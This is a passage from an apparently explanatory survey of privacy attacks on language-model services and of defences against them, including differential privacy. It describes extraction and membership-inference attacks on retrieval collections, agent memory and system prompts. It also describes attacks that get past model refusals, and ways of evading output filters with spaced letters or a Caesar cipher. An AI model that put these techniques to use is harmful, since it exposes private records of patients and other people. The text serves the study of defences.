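| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.3 | 44.4 | 50.1 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.2 | 3.3 | 43.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 46.2 | 65.3 | 27.8 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8 | 64.4 | 14.0 | 39.2 |

Neither attack is reliably better, so a developer who tested only one could badly misjudge the risk. The 88.3% for Gemini represents about 880 of the 577,401 emails in the collection, or 0.15%. The 50.1% represents about 500 of the 3,633 medical documents, or 14%.

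*LeakDojo* explains most of these differences with a simple product. If $s$ is the share of queries that get the model to copy a record, and $u$ is the number of different records the queries retrieve, as a share of the maximum, then

$$\text{leakage} \approx s \times u.$$

For GPT-5.1 and the email collection, the keyword attack had $s = 0.99$ and $u = 0.857$, which predicts 84.8% against a measured 83.2%. The continuation attack still retrieved 57.6% of the maximum, but the model copied a record in reply to only 4% of the attack's queries. This low rate may be due more to how the attack's instruction was phrased than to GPT-5.1, which copied readily for the keyword attack.

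More queries bring diminishing returns. In a longer run, the keyword attack covered 30% of a collection after 500 queries, 47% after 1,000, 73% after 3,000 and 84% after 6,000. The last thousand queries added only 1.5 percentage points.

Some of this slowdown is unavoidable. Suppose every query to the clinic's tool returned four of its 2,600 consultations at random. After $q$ queries, the expected share that had appeared at least once would be

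$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{4}{2600}\right)^q,$$

which is 63% after 650 queries and 95% after 2,000. A real search is usually less helpful to the attacker, because it returns some records again and again, while others are rarely the closest match to anything. The attacker doesn't know the size of the collection either, so they can only estimate how much is left.

Researchers disagree about how practical these attacks are. Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ALDEN*, write that existing attacks usually have low extraction rates and limited practical effect. *SNAPRAG* (2026) adds that attacks which use a language model to write their queries often need a large and unpredictable number of them. Both papers introduce new attacks, so the researchers have a reason to stress the weaknesses of the old ones. Still, the clinic would have a good chance of noticing thousands of queries from one account.

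Refusals do not reliably prevent extraction. When He and colleagues attacked a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the earlier extraction attacks they tried recovered nothing, but their own attack, SECRET, recovered 35% of the data. SECRET adapts its instructions to the target model, uses random text to find a few records, and then searches for the neighbours of each one. The attacker had no prior knowledge of the documents and could not alter the system.

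### Agents that remember earlier users

Some AI agents (programs that use tools to carry out tasks) store past requests and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks. One user's request can then appear in the agent's context while it works for another user.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested two agents running on GPT-4o, each with 200 stored requests. The attacker knew only what kind of work each agent did. With 30 queries, the attacker recovered 50 stored requests from an agent that helps clinicians search health records and 26 from a shopping agent.

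The agents revealed nearly everything they retrieved, 50 of 55 requests in the first case and 26 of 27 in the second. The attack was limited mainly by queries that kept retrieving the same requests. How often this happened depended heavily on the search method. The health-record agent compared texts by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. With a search by meaning, the attack recovered only 20 to 27 requests, probably because the attacker's queries all had similar meanings. An attacker who worked out the search method could vary the queries to suit it, for example by adding a different product to each.

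Keeping each user's memory separate stops this attack, because another user's query can no longer retrieve the records. Attackers can still reach the records in other ways. For example, *Isolated but Exposed* uses a malicious tool, instead of a user account, to attack agents with separate memories.

### Telling a real record from an invented one

Unlike the researchers who measured these numbers, a real attacker has no true record to check the output against. If the clinic's tool produces a message from a woman with a tremor and a family history of Parkinson's disease, the message could be real, invented, or real with an invented ending.

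Some outputs mix copied text with text the model made up, with nothing to mark where the copying stops. Qi and colleagues noticed that when a retrieved chunk broke off partway, models tended to write their own continuation instead of moving on to the next chunk.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *RepeatLeakage* that attackers can trust a model's output when they ask it to repeat something, because repeating draws on the context and not on the weights. They tested three open models on completing a factual sentence, such as one about the capital of France, and on repeating the same sentence. They then added noise to the model's representation of a noun in the sentence. On one set of facts, Llama 3's probability of giving the right answer fell from 0.92 to 0.40, while its probability of starting the repetition correctly fell only from 0.75 to 0.69.

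This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Peng and colleagues scored only the first token of the repetition and added noise only to later words. A model can get the first token of "The capital of France is" right without using the word "France". The experiment doesn't show that the model would get a blood count right eighty words into a patient's letter.

Their extraction results are more direct evidence. They gave the three models 90 system prompts that had leaked from OpenAI's store of customised chatbots, and tried to recover them. A single attempt recovered between 69% and 78% of the prompts almost perfectly, scoring at least 99% on BERTScore, which compares texts by the embeddings of their words. Single attempts to recover a specified part of an earlier conversation were this accurate between 30% and 58% of the time. They also report success on the ChatGPT website, but give no rate.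 Even in the controlled tests, an attacker with one output and no original could not have told whether the attempt had worked.

Asking several times can help an attacker tell whether an extracted prompt is real. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito reasoned that if differently worded requests produce the same hidden prompt, the model is less likely to have made it up. They trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the real prompt each one contained by comparing it with other extractions of the same prompt. When the estimate was at least 90%, the extraction was correct more than nine times in ten for five of the models they tested, and about eight times in ten for a sixth, Alpaca-7B.

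How much agreement proves depends on what the outputs agree about. Suppose a model without the record invents a detail, choosing each possible value $v$ with probability $p_v$. The probability that $n$ independent inventions are all the same is

$$\sum_v p_v^{\,n}.$$

Three matching answers are good evidence of a real record only if the model is unlikely to invent the same detail three times. If it invents a blood count from 50 equally likely values, three inventions will agree about once in 2,500 times. If the detail is stock advice that the model gives 80% of the time, such as drinking plenty of fluids, three inventions will agree more than half the time, so a match is almost no evidence. With greedy decoding, sending the same query again proves nothing, because the output should not change.

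The formula also assumes that the inventions are independent, but they all come from the same model, which may invent similar text each time. *Just Ask* counted an extraction as successful if repeated and differently worded attempts gave similar enough descriptions of the system prompt. By that measure it succeeded on all 41 models, but only 2% of the extractions were word for word, and 68% contained little beyond the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless. Eleven models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one, however the researchers asked. They had probably picked up the false answer from other models' outputs in their training data.

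In controlled tests where the researchers knew the real prompts, agreement correlated strongly with accuracy (0.94). This supports using agreement to rank extractions from a known kind of prompt, but a high score may not mean the same thing for a model that gives generic or false descriptions of itself.

Even comparing extracted text with a published original may not show whether the extraction is accurate. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito extracted the system prompt of Claude 3 Sonnet in several languages and got the same text each time, but it lacked three sentences from Anthropic's published version and contained one extra. They thought Anthropic had probably updated the prompt in between, but the model could also have left out the same sentences every time.

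Agreement between outputs is harder to use as evidence that text is real when the text comes from a searchable collection than when it comes from a system prompt, which is the same for every query. Rewording a query may retrieve a different patient's message, so two outputs can disagree even when both are real. If the search always returns the same two similar messages, the model could also blend them the same way each time, and the outputs would agree on a patient who doesn't exist.

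An attacker who has part of a record can check the output better by sending half of what they know and seeing whether the model produces the other half. If it does, the new text that follows is more believable, though the model could still stop copying at any point. If chunks overlap, each newly recovered chunk should begin with the end of the last one, so a mismatch would expose an invented ending. The attacker can also check some details elsewhere, such as by calling a phone number, but can't easily confirm others, such as a stranger's symptoms.

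These doubts matter less to someone stealing a collection in bulk. *LeakDojo* found that raising the similarity needed to count as a leak from 0.3 to 0.9 usually made little difference, because models tended either to copy a whole record or to refuse. A thief with several hundred medical documents can also accept a few bad ones. But an employer asking about one woman's tremor has only one output to judge, and the woman could lose her job over a diagnosis the model made up.

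## Defences without a formal guarantee

A company can try to stop a repeat attack by changing the stored records, the query, the model's instructions or the reply. It can also spread the records over several model calls and combine the answers. None of these measures has a proven limit on how much can still leak.

### Replacing the stored records

A model can't copy a patient's words from its context if the context doesn't contain them. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data*, tried this approach with 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors. When the search found a conversation, the system gave the model a synthetic version instead of the original.

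Language models wrote these versions in two stages. In the first, they summarised each conversation under headings such as symptoms, medical history and treatment, then wrote a new conversation from the summary. In the second, one model compared the new version with the original and listed privacy problems, and another fixed them. They repeated this until the first model judged the result safe. One original described a patient who was 25, had been married for five years and had had an ectopic pregnancy. The first stage dropped the length of the marriage but kept the age, and the second made the remaining details less specific.

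Zeng and colleagues then attacked the system with 250 queries that named a disease and asked the model to repeat its context. They did the same with Wikipedia articles into which they had inserted contact details from the Enron emails. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| What the model received | Patient records recovered | Medical queries that produced copied text | Contact details recovered |
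|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 75 | 132 | 167 |
| Simple paraphrases | 42 | 81 | 28 |
| Synthetic, first stage only | 12 | 36 | 3 |
| Synthetic, both stages | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Simple paraphrasing was unreliable. With Llama 3, the attack recovered 17 patient records from the paraphrases and only 7 from the originals.

The researchers also compared 100 synthetic medical records with their originals. One contained the kind of information the attack targeted, and one closely resembled its original. This is better evidence than a failed attack, because an attacker can extract no more text from the model's context than the synthetic records contain. But the comparison measured shared wording, so it could miss a diagnosis revealed in entirely new words.

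Zeng and colleagues did not test membership inference. Each synthetic record still stands for one patient, and the search finds it through that patient's original text. An attacker who asks about facts from the woman's message about her tremor might therefore get answers that show she is in the collection.

The synthetic records cost about $0.003 each, or $8 for the clinic's 2,600 consultations. Their effect on answer quality is harder to judge. On ROUGE-L, which here measured overlap with real doctors' answers, the model scored 0.077 with no records, 0.079 with the original records and 0.094 with the synthetic ones. Because the originals barely improved the score, this test could hardly have detected a loss of useful information in the synthetic records.

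### Screening and rewording queries

A query that contains part of a document is usually much more similar to that document than to any other. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses this to detect attacks. When a query is unusually similar to a single document, the paper's system, Mirabel, hides that document from the model.

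An ordinary user may also want one particular document. Nguyen and colleagues tested Mirabel on three collections where this was common. On scientific papers, it flagged nearly all the queries from S²MIA, the attack that submits part of a document and compares the reply with the rest, but it also flagged 88% of ordinary queries. On COVID-19 papers, it flagged 54% of S²MIA's queries and 52% of ordinary ones. Each false alarm would deprive a user of the document most relevant to their question.

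Kulkarni and colleagues suggest checking whether the submitted text stops partway through a sentence. They also suggest having the service accept the text and the question separately and add its own labels, so that the model answers the question instead of continuing the text. This should hinder a repeat attack with little overhead, but it only suits services with a fixed query format.

A service could also have a model reword each query before the search. In Kulkarni and colleagues' tests, the Repeat attack worked less well when the attacker had only a paraphrase of the record. Rewording queries might give some of the same protection, although the attacker would still have the exact record to compare with the completion.

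Tests of rewording against other attacks have given conflicting results. In *BudgetLeak*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) found that rewording lowered the AUROC of S²MIA's threshold version from 0.650 to 0.594 on medical conversations. Nguyen and colleagues found that rewording made S²MIA stronger on all three of their collections, raising the AUROC from 0.711 to 0.883 on one. *DCMI* reports that rewording reduced its own attack's AUROC to about 0.5, but the same attack scored at least 0.843 against rewording in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. The effect probably depends on how much the rewording changes and on the rest of the system, so a company would have to test it on its own service.

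### Instructing the model not to mention its examples

A developer can add an instruction to the prompt with almost no effort. Wen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write one and got an instruction for the model to respond "without directly mentioning or alluding to any specific examples, demonstrations, or instances" from the prompt. They put this after the demonstrations and repeated their attacks.

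The instruction weakened Inquiry, which asks the model directly whether it has seen a text, but only on the TREC questions. Brainwash became slightly weaker in most tests, though the differences were not statistically significant. Wen and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the extra distance the instruction put between the demonstrations and the query. The instruction did little against Repeat, which became stronger in some settings.

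They don't explain the increase. The instruction may fail partly because it forbids talking about the examples, while a repeat attack only requires the model to finish a sentence. The model can do that by copying an example without referring to it as one.

Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested a defensive instruction on a searchable collection. S²MIA's AUROC rose on all three collections, including from 0.711 to 0.850 on medical documents. The same instruction slightly weakened the attack that asks the model to fill in missing words, so a developer who tested only that attack would have concluded that the instruction helped.

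### Rewriting replies

The company can also let the model copy and then change the reply before the user sees it. Wen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite each reply, which weakened Repeat on all three of their datasets. Before rewriting, many members' completions had similarity scores close to 1, because the model had reproduced the demonstration almost exactly. Afterwards, the scores were more spread out.

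Rewriting weakened the attack most at low false-positive rates. In the earlier example with five members and five non-members, a threshold of 0.9 identified three members with no false alarms. If rewriting lowers the members' scores to 0.87, 0.85, 0.82, 0.79 and 0.68, and the highest non-member still scores 0.88, an attacker who wants no false alarms can't identify any members. But a threshold of 0.78 still identifies four members with one false alarm. Rewriting removes the near-perfect matches that made some identifications almost certain, but most members may still score higher than most non-members.

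Rewriting offers much less protection against extraction. A good rewrite keeps the meaning, which is what the attacker wants. If the model copies the message about a fluttering feeling in the upper right back, a reworded version will still reveal the patient's other symptoms and test results. A rewrite that removed these details would also remove them from legitimate answers. Rewriting also requires a second model call for every reply, and if another company runs that model, the clinic sends that company the text it wants to protect.

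Wen and colleagues note that rewriting replies is not a suitable defence against Inquiry or Brainwash, because those attacks need only a yes, a no or a label, which can't be changed without making the answer wrong. Even so, rewriting can disrupt an attack that relies on particular words. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the replies in their *BudgetLeak* tests, the AUROC of the attack that asks 30 yes-or-no questions fell from 0.820 to 0.490. The reworded replies used words like "Affirmative" instead of "Yes", which the attack's scoring did not recognise. An attacker could fix this by having another model sort the replies into yes and no.

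### Blocking and shortening replies

A simpler filter compares each reply with the prompt and returns nothing if too much of the wording overlaps. Wen and colleagues consider this weaker than rewriting because an attacker can disguise the copied text. For example, the attacker can ask the model to put extra spaces between the letters or to write in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed distance along the alphabet. The filter then finds no match, but the attacker can easily restore the original. Even without such tricks, a loose paraphrase could get through.

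A blocked reply can reveal membership. If the clinic's tool completes most openings but returns nothing for the opening of one patient's record, the attacker has good reason to think the model was about to copy that record. The filter could also block harmless text, such as a standard paragraph about when to seek help.

Allowing only replies from a fixed list is much harder to get around, but it would make a tool that writes medical advice useless.

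Limits on reply length particularly hinder Repeat. If a service allowed only 25 tokens per reply, or about 19 words, one query would return only a small part of a long letter. An attacker who has the whole letter could start from a different sentence each time, so the limit may only force them to send more queries.

It is even less effective against attacks that need only a few words of output. In Kulkarni and colleagues' reference-model attack, the attacker requests one token at a time, and their other attack needs only a short answer to a question. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that services refuse requests for a single token, but the attacker could request a longer reply and read only the first token, which would be the same under greedy decoding.

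*BudgetLeak* uses the length limit to detect whether a record is in the collection. The attacker sends the same question with limits from 10 to 270 tokens and measures how quickly the reply approaches the true answer as the limit rises. The reply improves faster when the record is in the collection, because the model can copy the answer. This attack had an AUROC of 0.997 on medical conversations, and 0.991 after GPT-4o rewrote the replies. This version of the attack trains on an imitation of the target system, which an outsider may struggle to build. It also requires a service that lets users choose the limit, so a company could hinder it by fixing the limit. However, a low fixed limit would cut off useful answers, and a high one would leave enough tokens for Repeat to work.

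### Combining several calls

An ensemble divides the private records among several prompts, sends the user's query with each, and combines the results. Duan and colleagues tested this on classification tasks with GPT-2, using 50 prompts of four demonstrations each, with no record in more than one prompt. They combined the results by either averaging the models' probabilities or taking a majority vote.

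Averaging reduces the influence of a record that appears in only one prompt. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of $p$ without the record and $p + d$ with it. The average over $K$ prompts is then

$$\frac{(K-1)\,p + (p+d)}{K} = p + \frac{d}{K}.$$

If the record raises the probability by 0.25 in its own prompt, it raises the average over 50 prompts by only 0.005. In a majority vote, it can change at most one of the 50 votes.

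Against an ensemble of 50 prompts, Duan and colleagues' attack did little better than guessing, and 16 prompts were enough to bring its average AUROC below 0.55 on every dataset. The model's accuracy on news stories also rose, from 73% for the average single prompt to 82% for the averaged ensemble. The ensemble needs a model call for every prompt, although a company can run them in parallel. It also uses 200 people's records instead of four, so more people face the smaller risk.

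The protection is weakest when the vote is close. If the other 49 prompts split 25 to 24, the last prompt can create a tie or settle the result, and a single record may determine its vote. Differentially private ensembles add random noise to hide such cases.

Free text is harder to combine, because two models rarely write the same sentence. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore combined words:

1. The service retrieves several similar records and puts them in separate prompts.
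2. The model answers the user's question once with each prompt.
3. The service collects the words that appear most often across the answers.
4. The model writes a final answer based on those words.

If one patient's record mentions a blood count of 1700, that number will probably appear in only one answer and be removed. Advice to rest and drink fluids may appear in all of them and be kept. The defence works less well if the collection contains near-copies of a record, because the same private detail can then appear in several answers. It may also remove an unusual fact that a legitimate user needs.

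Kulkarni and colleagues tested the defence against their answers-only attack, giving the attacker the exact text. These results compare an ensemble of five prompts with no defence. SQuADShifts combines passages from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews.

| Collection and model | AUROC, no defence | AUROC, ensemble | Members found at 1% false positives, no defence | Members found at 1% false positives, ensemble | Members found at 5% false positives, no defence | Members found at 5% false positives, ensemble |
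|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Gemma-2B | 0.873 | 0.570 | 10.0% | 4.4% | 38.9% | 9.0% |
| SQuAD, Pythia | 0.875 | 0.518 | 12.2% | 1.3% | 45.1% | 5.3% |
| SQuADShifts, Gemma-2B | 0.867 | 0.538 | 10.8% | 3.2% | 39.3% | 9.2% |
| NewsQA, Gemma-2B | 0.894 | 0.546 | 24.1% | 8.0% | 66.1% | 12.5% |

They report that the defence cut true-positive rates at low false-positive rates by a factor of up to five in most cases. A few rates fell further, and a few rose. With only two prompts on NewsQA, for example, the attack on Gemma found 25.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly more than without the defence. The paper also gives identical ensemble results for Pythia on NewsQA and SQuADShifts, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

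These tests did not include the Repeat attack. The ensemble should severely disrupt it, because a list of frequent words doesn't preserve the order of a patient's sentences. Kulkarni and colleagues also don't report how much worse the answers became for ordinary users.

### Judging a defence by known attacks

The evidence for all these defences comes from the attacks that researchers happened to try. Wen and colleagues got their best results by combining an instruction and rewriting with differentially private demonstrations, but they too measured success by running their own attacks. Duan and colleagues encourage companies to attack their own prompts before release and add protection if the attack works. This can expose a bad defence, but if the attack fails, a better attack might still work.

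An attacker who knows or guesses what the defence does can also adapt. For example, if the clinic rewrites its replies, the attacker can stop comparing the wording and ask what the patient's blood count was.

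## What differential privacy promises against the attack

Differential privacy (DP) limits what an attacker can learn about one record using any attack, including those nobody has invented yet. A service achieves this by adding a calculated amount of randomness to its answers. The limit holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the method works and has every other record in the collection.

### The definition

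Take two versions of the clinic's collection, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one consultation. These are neighbouring datasets. Let $M$ be the whole process that turns a collection into an answer, including its random choices. $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set $S$ of possible answers,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

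If $\delta$ is 0, one consultation can multiply or divide the probability of any answer by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. That factor is about 1.1 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 2,981 at $\varepsilon = 8$.

In the simplest case, the clinic publishes a count, such as the number of consultations that mention a tremor. One consultation changes the count by at most 1. The clinic can add random noise from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of noise $z$ is proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon |z|}$. Changing the true count by 1 then changes the probability of each published number by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition requires.

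Without added randomness, the clinic's question-answering tool can't satisfy the definition in any useful way. With greedy decoding, if one patient's message changes the model's output from one sentence to another, the new sentence has probability 1 with the message and 0 without it, so no finite $\varepsilon$ satisfies the definition.

The other parameter, $\delta$, allows a small chance of failure, and the failure can be serious. A service that published one of the clinic's 2,600 consultations in full, chosen at random, would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/2600$. Researchers therefore usually keep $\delta$ well below one divided by the number of records. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, suggests $10^{-6}$ or less.

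DP also survives post-processing, which means that nothing anyone does to a private answer afterwards can weaken the guarantee. The attacker can compute embeddings, train a classifier on the scores or compare the answer with leaked emails, and the clinic can correct the answer's grammar or translate it. But the guarantee would no longer apply if the clinic had a model polish the answer using the original consultations again.

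### One record or one person

The guarantee protects whatever differs between the two neighbouring datasets. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) call this the privacy unit in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*. They note that deployments often protect one user or one user's data for one day, and some protect a single action or whether someone made a trip in a given week.

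For the clinic, the obvious unit to protect is one consultation. A patient who has written five times then gets weaker protection. Removing all five messages takes five steps between neighbouring datasets, and each step can multiply a probability by $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\delta = 0$, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ per consultation becomes $\varepsilon = 5$ for that patient. Protection also weakens in the same way for a fact that appears in several people's records, such as an inherited illness that a woman, her brother and her son have each described. To protect patients instead of consultations, the clinic could group each patient's messages into one record before applying DP.

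Researchers also disagree about how neighbouring datasets may differ. Some allow adding or removing a record, and others allow replacing one. Steinke points out that a replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a method with $\varepsilon = 4$ under the first definition may have $\varepsilon = 8$ under the second. Two services that advertise the same $\varepsilon$ may therefore offer different protection.

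### The limit on any membership test

Let $S$ be the set of all completions that would make a repeat attack flag the record. The probability of landing in $S$ is the true-positive rate (TPR) if the record is in the collection and the false-positive rate (FPR) if it isn't. The definition of DP then gives

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \text{FPR} + \delta .$$

This argument holds no matter how the attacker chose $S$, so it covers every membership test. *That which we call private* (2019) states the same limit for models trained with DP.

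Applying the definition to the completions that don't trigger a flag, with the two datasets swapped, gives a second limit:

$$1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - \text{TPR}) + \delta .$$

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, add the two inequalities and rearrange them to limit the advantage, which is TPR minus FPR. With $\delta = 0$,

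$$\text{Adv} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}.$$

Earlier proofs gave looser limits. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the first limit on the advantage was 1.72, which rules nothing out because the advantage can't exceed 1. The second was 0.63, and this one is 0.46. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that some attacks on some methods reach this last limit, so no general proof can lower it.

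The limit on AUROC follows from the same two inequalities. On a graph of TPR against FPR, they confine every attack to the area below two straight lines, which meet where FPR is $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and TPR is $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. The area under those lines is

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

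| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible advantage | Highest possible AUROC | Most members an attack can find at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.9993 | 0.9997 | 99.97% |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, an attack may still do noticeably better than guessing, but it can't identify many members without also flagging many non-members. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing, since it allows an AUROC as high as 0.9997. When Joo and colleagues ran the repeat attack on their private medical tool, the attack's AUROC stayed around or below 0.6 even at $\varepsilon = 8$, but the guarantee is not a reason to expect a stronger attack to fail too.

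### Why real attacks often fall short of the limit

The limit holds even against an attacker who knows every other record, but few attackers know that much. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) studies attackers who know only that the private data is a random half of a larger pool. It constructs a method that does not satisfy DP for any finite $\varepsilon$ but still limits such an attacker's accuracy to two in three. A method with a large $\varepsilon$ can therefore protect well in practice, but the clinic would be relying on an assumption about what attackers know.

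Another reason is that a single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ can describe a method poorly. Most methods satisfy a whole range of pairs, with a smaller $\delta$ for each larger $\varepsilon$, and the full range may rule out attacks that one pair allows. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from training an image classifier. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the single pair allowed an attack to find 99.95% of members, which implies an $\varepsilon$ of about 7.5. The full range allowed at most 61%. A company with a large $\varepsilon$ should therefore publish the full range if it can calculate one, since its method may be much more private than $\varepsilon$ alone indicates.

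An experiment can also produce results above the limit even when the proof is correct. The limit applies to comparisons of the same record inside and outside the collection, but many experiments compare members' records with those of different people. Humphries and colleagues sorted US census records into two clusters of similar people, trained models with DP on one cluster and took their non-members from the other. Standard attacks did far better than when the researchers mixed the clusters at random, and such dependencies between records could even lead to perfect membership inference. The models had learned what the people in one cluster had in common, and removing any one person from the training data would have changed the models little.

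### How far one answer can move a suspicion

With $\delta = 0$, an answer can multiply the odds that a record is a member by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. If the attacker starts with probability $\pi$, the highest probability they can reach is

$$\frac{\pi e^{\varepsilon}}{\pi e^{\varepsilon} + 1 - \pi}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$, an employer who starts with even odds that the clinic's tool uses a woman's message can become at most 73% sure that it does. A company testing leaked emails, with one member for every thousand non-members, can become at most 0.3% sure that an email is a member. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the employer can become almost certain and the company can become 75% sure. Kazan and colleagues also calculate the largest possible change in percentage points, which at $\varepsilon = 1$ is about 24, from 38% to 62%.

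A positive $\delta$ weakens the promise slightly, because an answer can occasionally move the attacker's belief further. In an example from Kazan and colleagues, a manager sees noisy totals from a staff survey with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-7}$. If the manager thought there was a 50% chance that a particular employee had answered "no", there is at least a 99% probability that the manager's estimate stays between 48% and 52% after seeing the totals.

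### Adding up the answers

These limits apply to one answer, but an attacker can ask again. Steinke gives the example of an employer who regularly sees how many employees are receiving cancer treatment. Each total looks harmless, but if it rises on the day someone takes time off for a medical appointment, the employer can guess why.

DP makes it possible to calculate the combined risk of several answers, a property researchers call composition. Suppose the clinic's tool uses fresh randomness for each answer. The probability of a series of answers is then the product of their separate probabilities, and one record can change each by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Over $k$ answers the factor is at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so the epsilons add up. Ten answers at $\varepsilon = 1$ can reach $\varepsilon = 10$, where the guarantee is practically worthless against membership inference. The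 epsilons still add up if the attacker chooses each query after reading the previous answers.

The attack by Kulkarni and colleagues sends about 400 prefixes of a news article, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ per answer the total $\varepsilon$ would reach about 400. The clinic can't avoid this by keeping a separate total for each account, because attackers can open several accounts or share their results.

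Simple addition assumes that every answer gives the attacker as much evidence as possible, all pointing the same way. With random noise this becomes very unlikely over many answers, much as a long run of coin tosses rarely gives only heads. Tighter accounting ignores these rare cases and counts their probability as part of $\delta$. If each of $k$ answers satisfies $\varepsilon$-DP, Steinke shows that together they satisfy $(\varepsilon_{\text{total}}, \delta)$-DP with

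$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \tfrac{1}{2}k\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

For a hundred answers at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a $\delta$ of $10^{-6}$, this gives 5.8, while simple addition gives 10. For ten answers at $\varepsilon = 1$, it gives 21.6, while simple addition still gives 10, so the clinic would use 10. Even the best possible accounting barely helps here, because the exact formula that Kazan and colleagues quote would require a $\delta$ of almost 0.04 to reduce the total from 10 to 8. Tighter accounting helps when a service gives many answers that each reveal very little.

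In practice, a service sets a total privacy budget and divides it among its answers. To give 1,000 answers with a total $\varepsilon$ of 1, the clinic could allot 0.001 to each under simple addition, or about 0.006 under the formula above. Both require a lot of noise. When the budget runs out, the clinic has to stop answering from those records, accept a weaker guarantee or, as Joo and colleagues suggest, switch to new records. It could also use the whole budget once to generate a set of artificial consultations, then answer any number of queries from those, because post-processing doesn't weaken the guarantee.

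### Drawing records at random

A service can reduce the privacy loss from each answer by using a random sample of its records. If a patient's consultation has a one in ten chance of being in the sample, then nine times out of ten it can't affect the answer. The attacker doesn't know whether the consultation was included, so any evidence in the answer is less convincing.

If each record has a probability $p$ of being in the sample, the new guarantee is

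$$\varepsilon' = \ln\!\big(1 + p\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\big), \qquad \delta' = p\,\delta .$$

Joo and colleagues use a version of this result from *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018). Sampling works best for methods that already have a small $\varepsilon$. With $p = 0.1$, it reduces an $\varepsilon$ of 1 to 0.16, so ten answers add up to 1.6 instead of 10, but it reduces an $\varepsilon$ of 8 only to 5.7.

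The clinic has to draw a new random sample for each answer and keep the choice secret. A search by meaning doesn't qualify, because the attacker's query influences which records it retrieves. $p$ can then be close to 1, and the benefit disappears. The clinic therefore has to choose between retrieving relevant records and getting the extra privacy of a random draw.

### What the promise means for extraction

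To apply the definition to extraction, let $S$ be every answer that contains a particular private detail. The limit then depends on how likely the model was to produce that detail without the patient's record. These are the highest possible probabilities with the record in the collection and $\delta = 0$:

| Probability without the record | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 3$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ |
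|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 5.4% | 40% | 99.97% |
| 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 20 in a million | 0.3% |
| 1 in a billion | 3 in a billion | 20 in a billion | 3 in a million |

The first row could describe a blood count that the model would otherwise pick from 50 equally likely values. The last row could describe a long, distinctive passage from a patient's letter. A guarantee of $\varepsilon = 8$ does almost nothing to hide the blood count, but still makes one answer very unlikely to reproduce the passage. A service can therefore be well protected against word-for-word extraction yet have no meaningful guarantee against membership inference.

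Repeated queries weaken this protection as well. Twenty answers, each at $\varepsilon = 1$, can have a total $\varepsilon$ of 20. If the passage had a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in at least one of the answers without the record, its chance with the record could be as high as about 49%.

DP doesn't hide text that the model would probably have produced anyway, such as a detail it can predict from the prefix. If a hundred letters contain the same paragraph about when to seek help, removing one letter leaves 99 copies, so the model can still reproduce the paragraph. The guarantee also covers only the clinic's collection, not any copy of a message that the model memorised in training.

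DP also leaves conclusions about a whole group visible. Kazan and colleagues give the example of a study finding that smoking causes lung cancer. Anyone who knows that a person smokes will think that person more likely to get the disease, whether or not the smoker took part in the study. Similarly, the clinic's tool might reveal that all its consultations come from people with Parkinson's disease. With a small total $\varepsilon$, DP would make it hard for an employer to confirm that the woman with the tremor is one of them. It would not stop the employer from learning that tremors can be a sign of Parkinson's and drawing a conclusion from the message they already have.

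## Differentially private methods and how they fare

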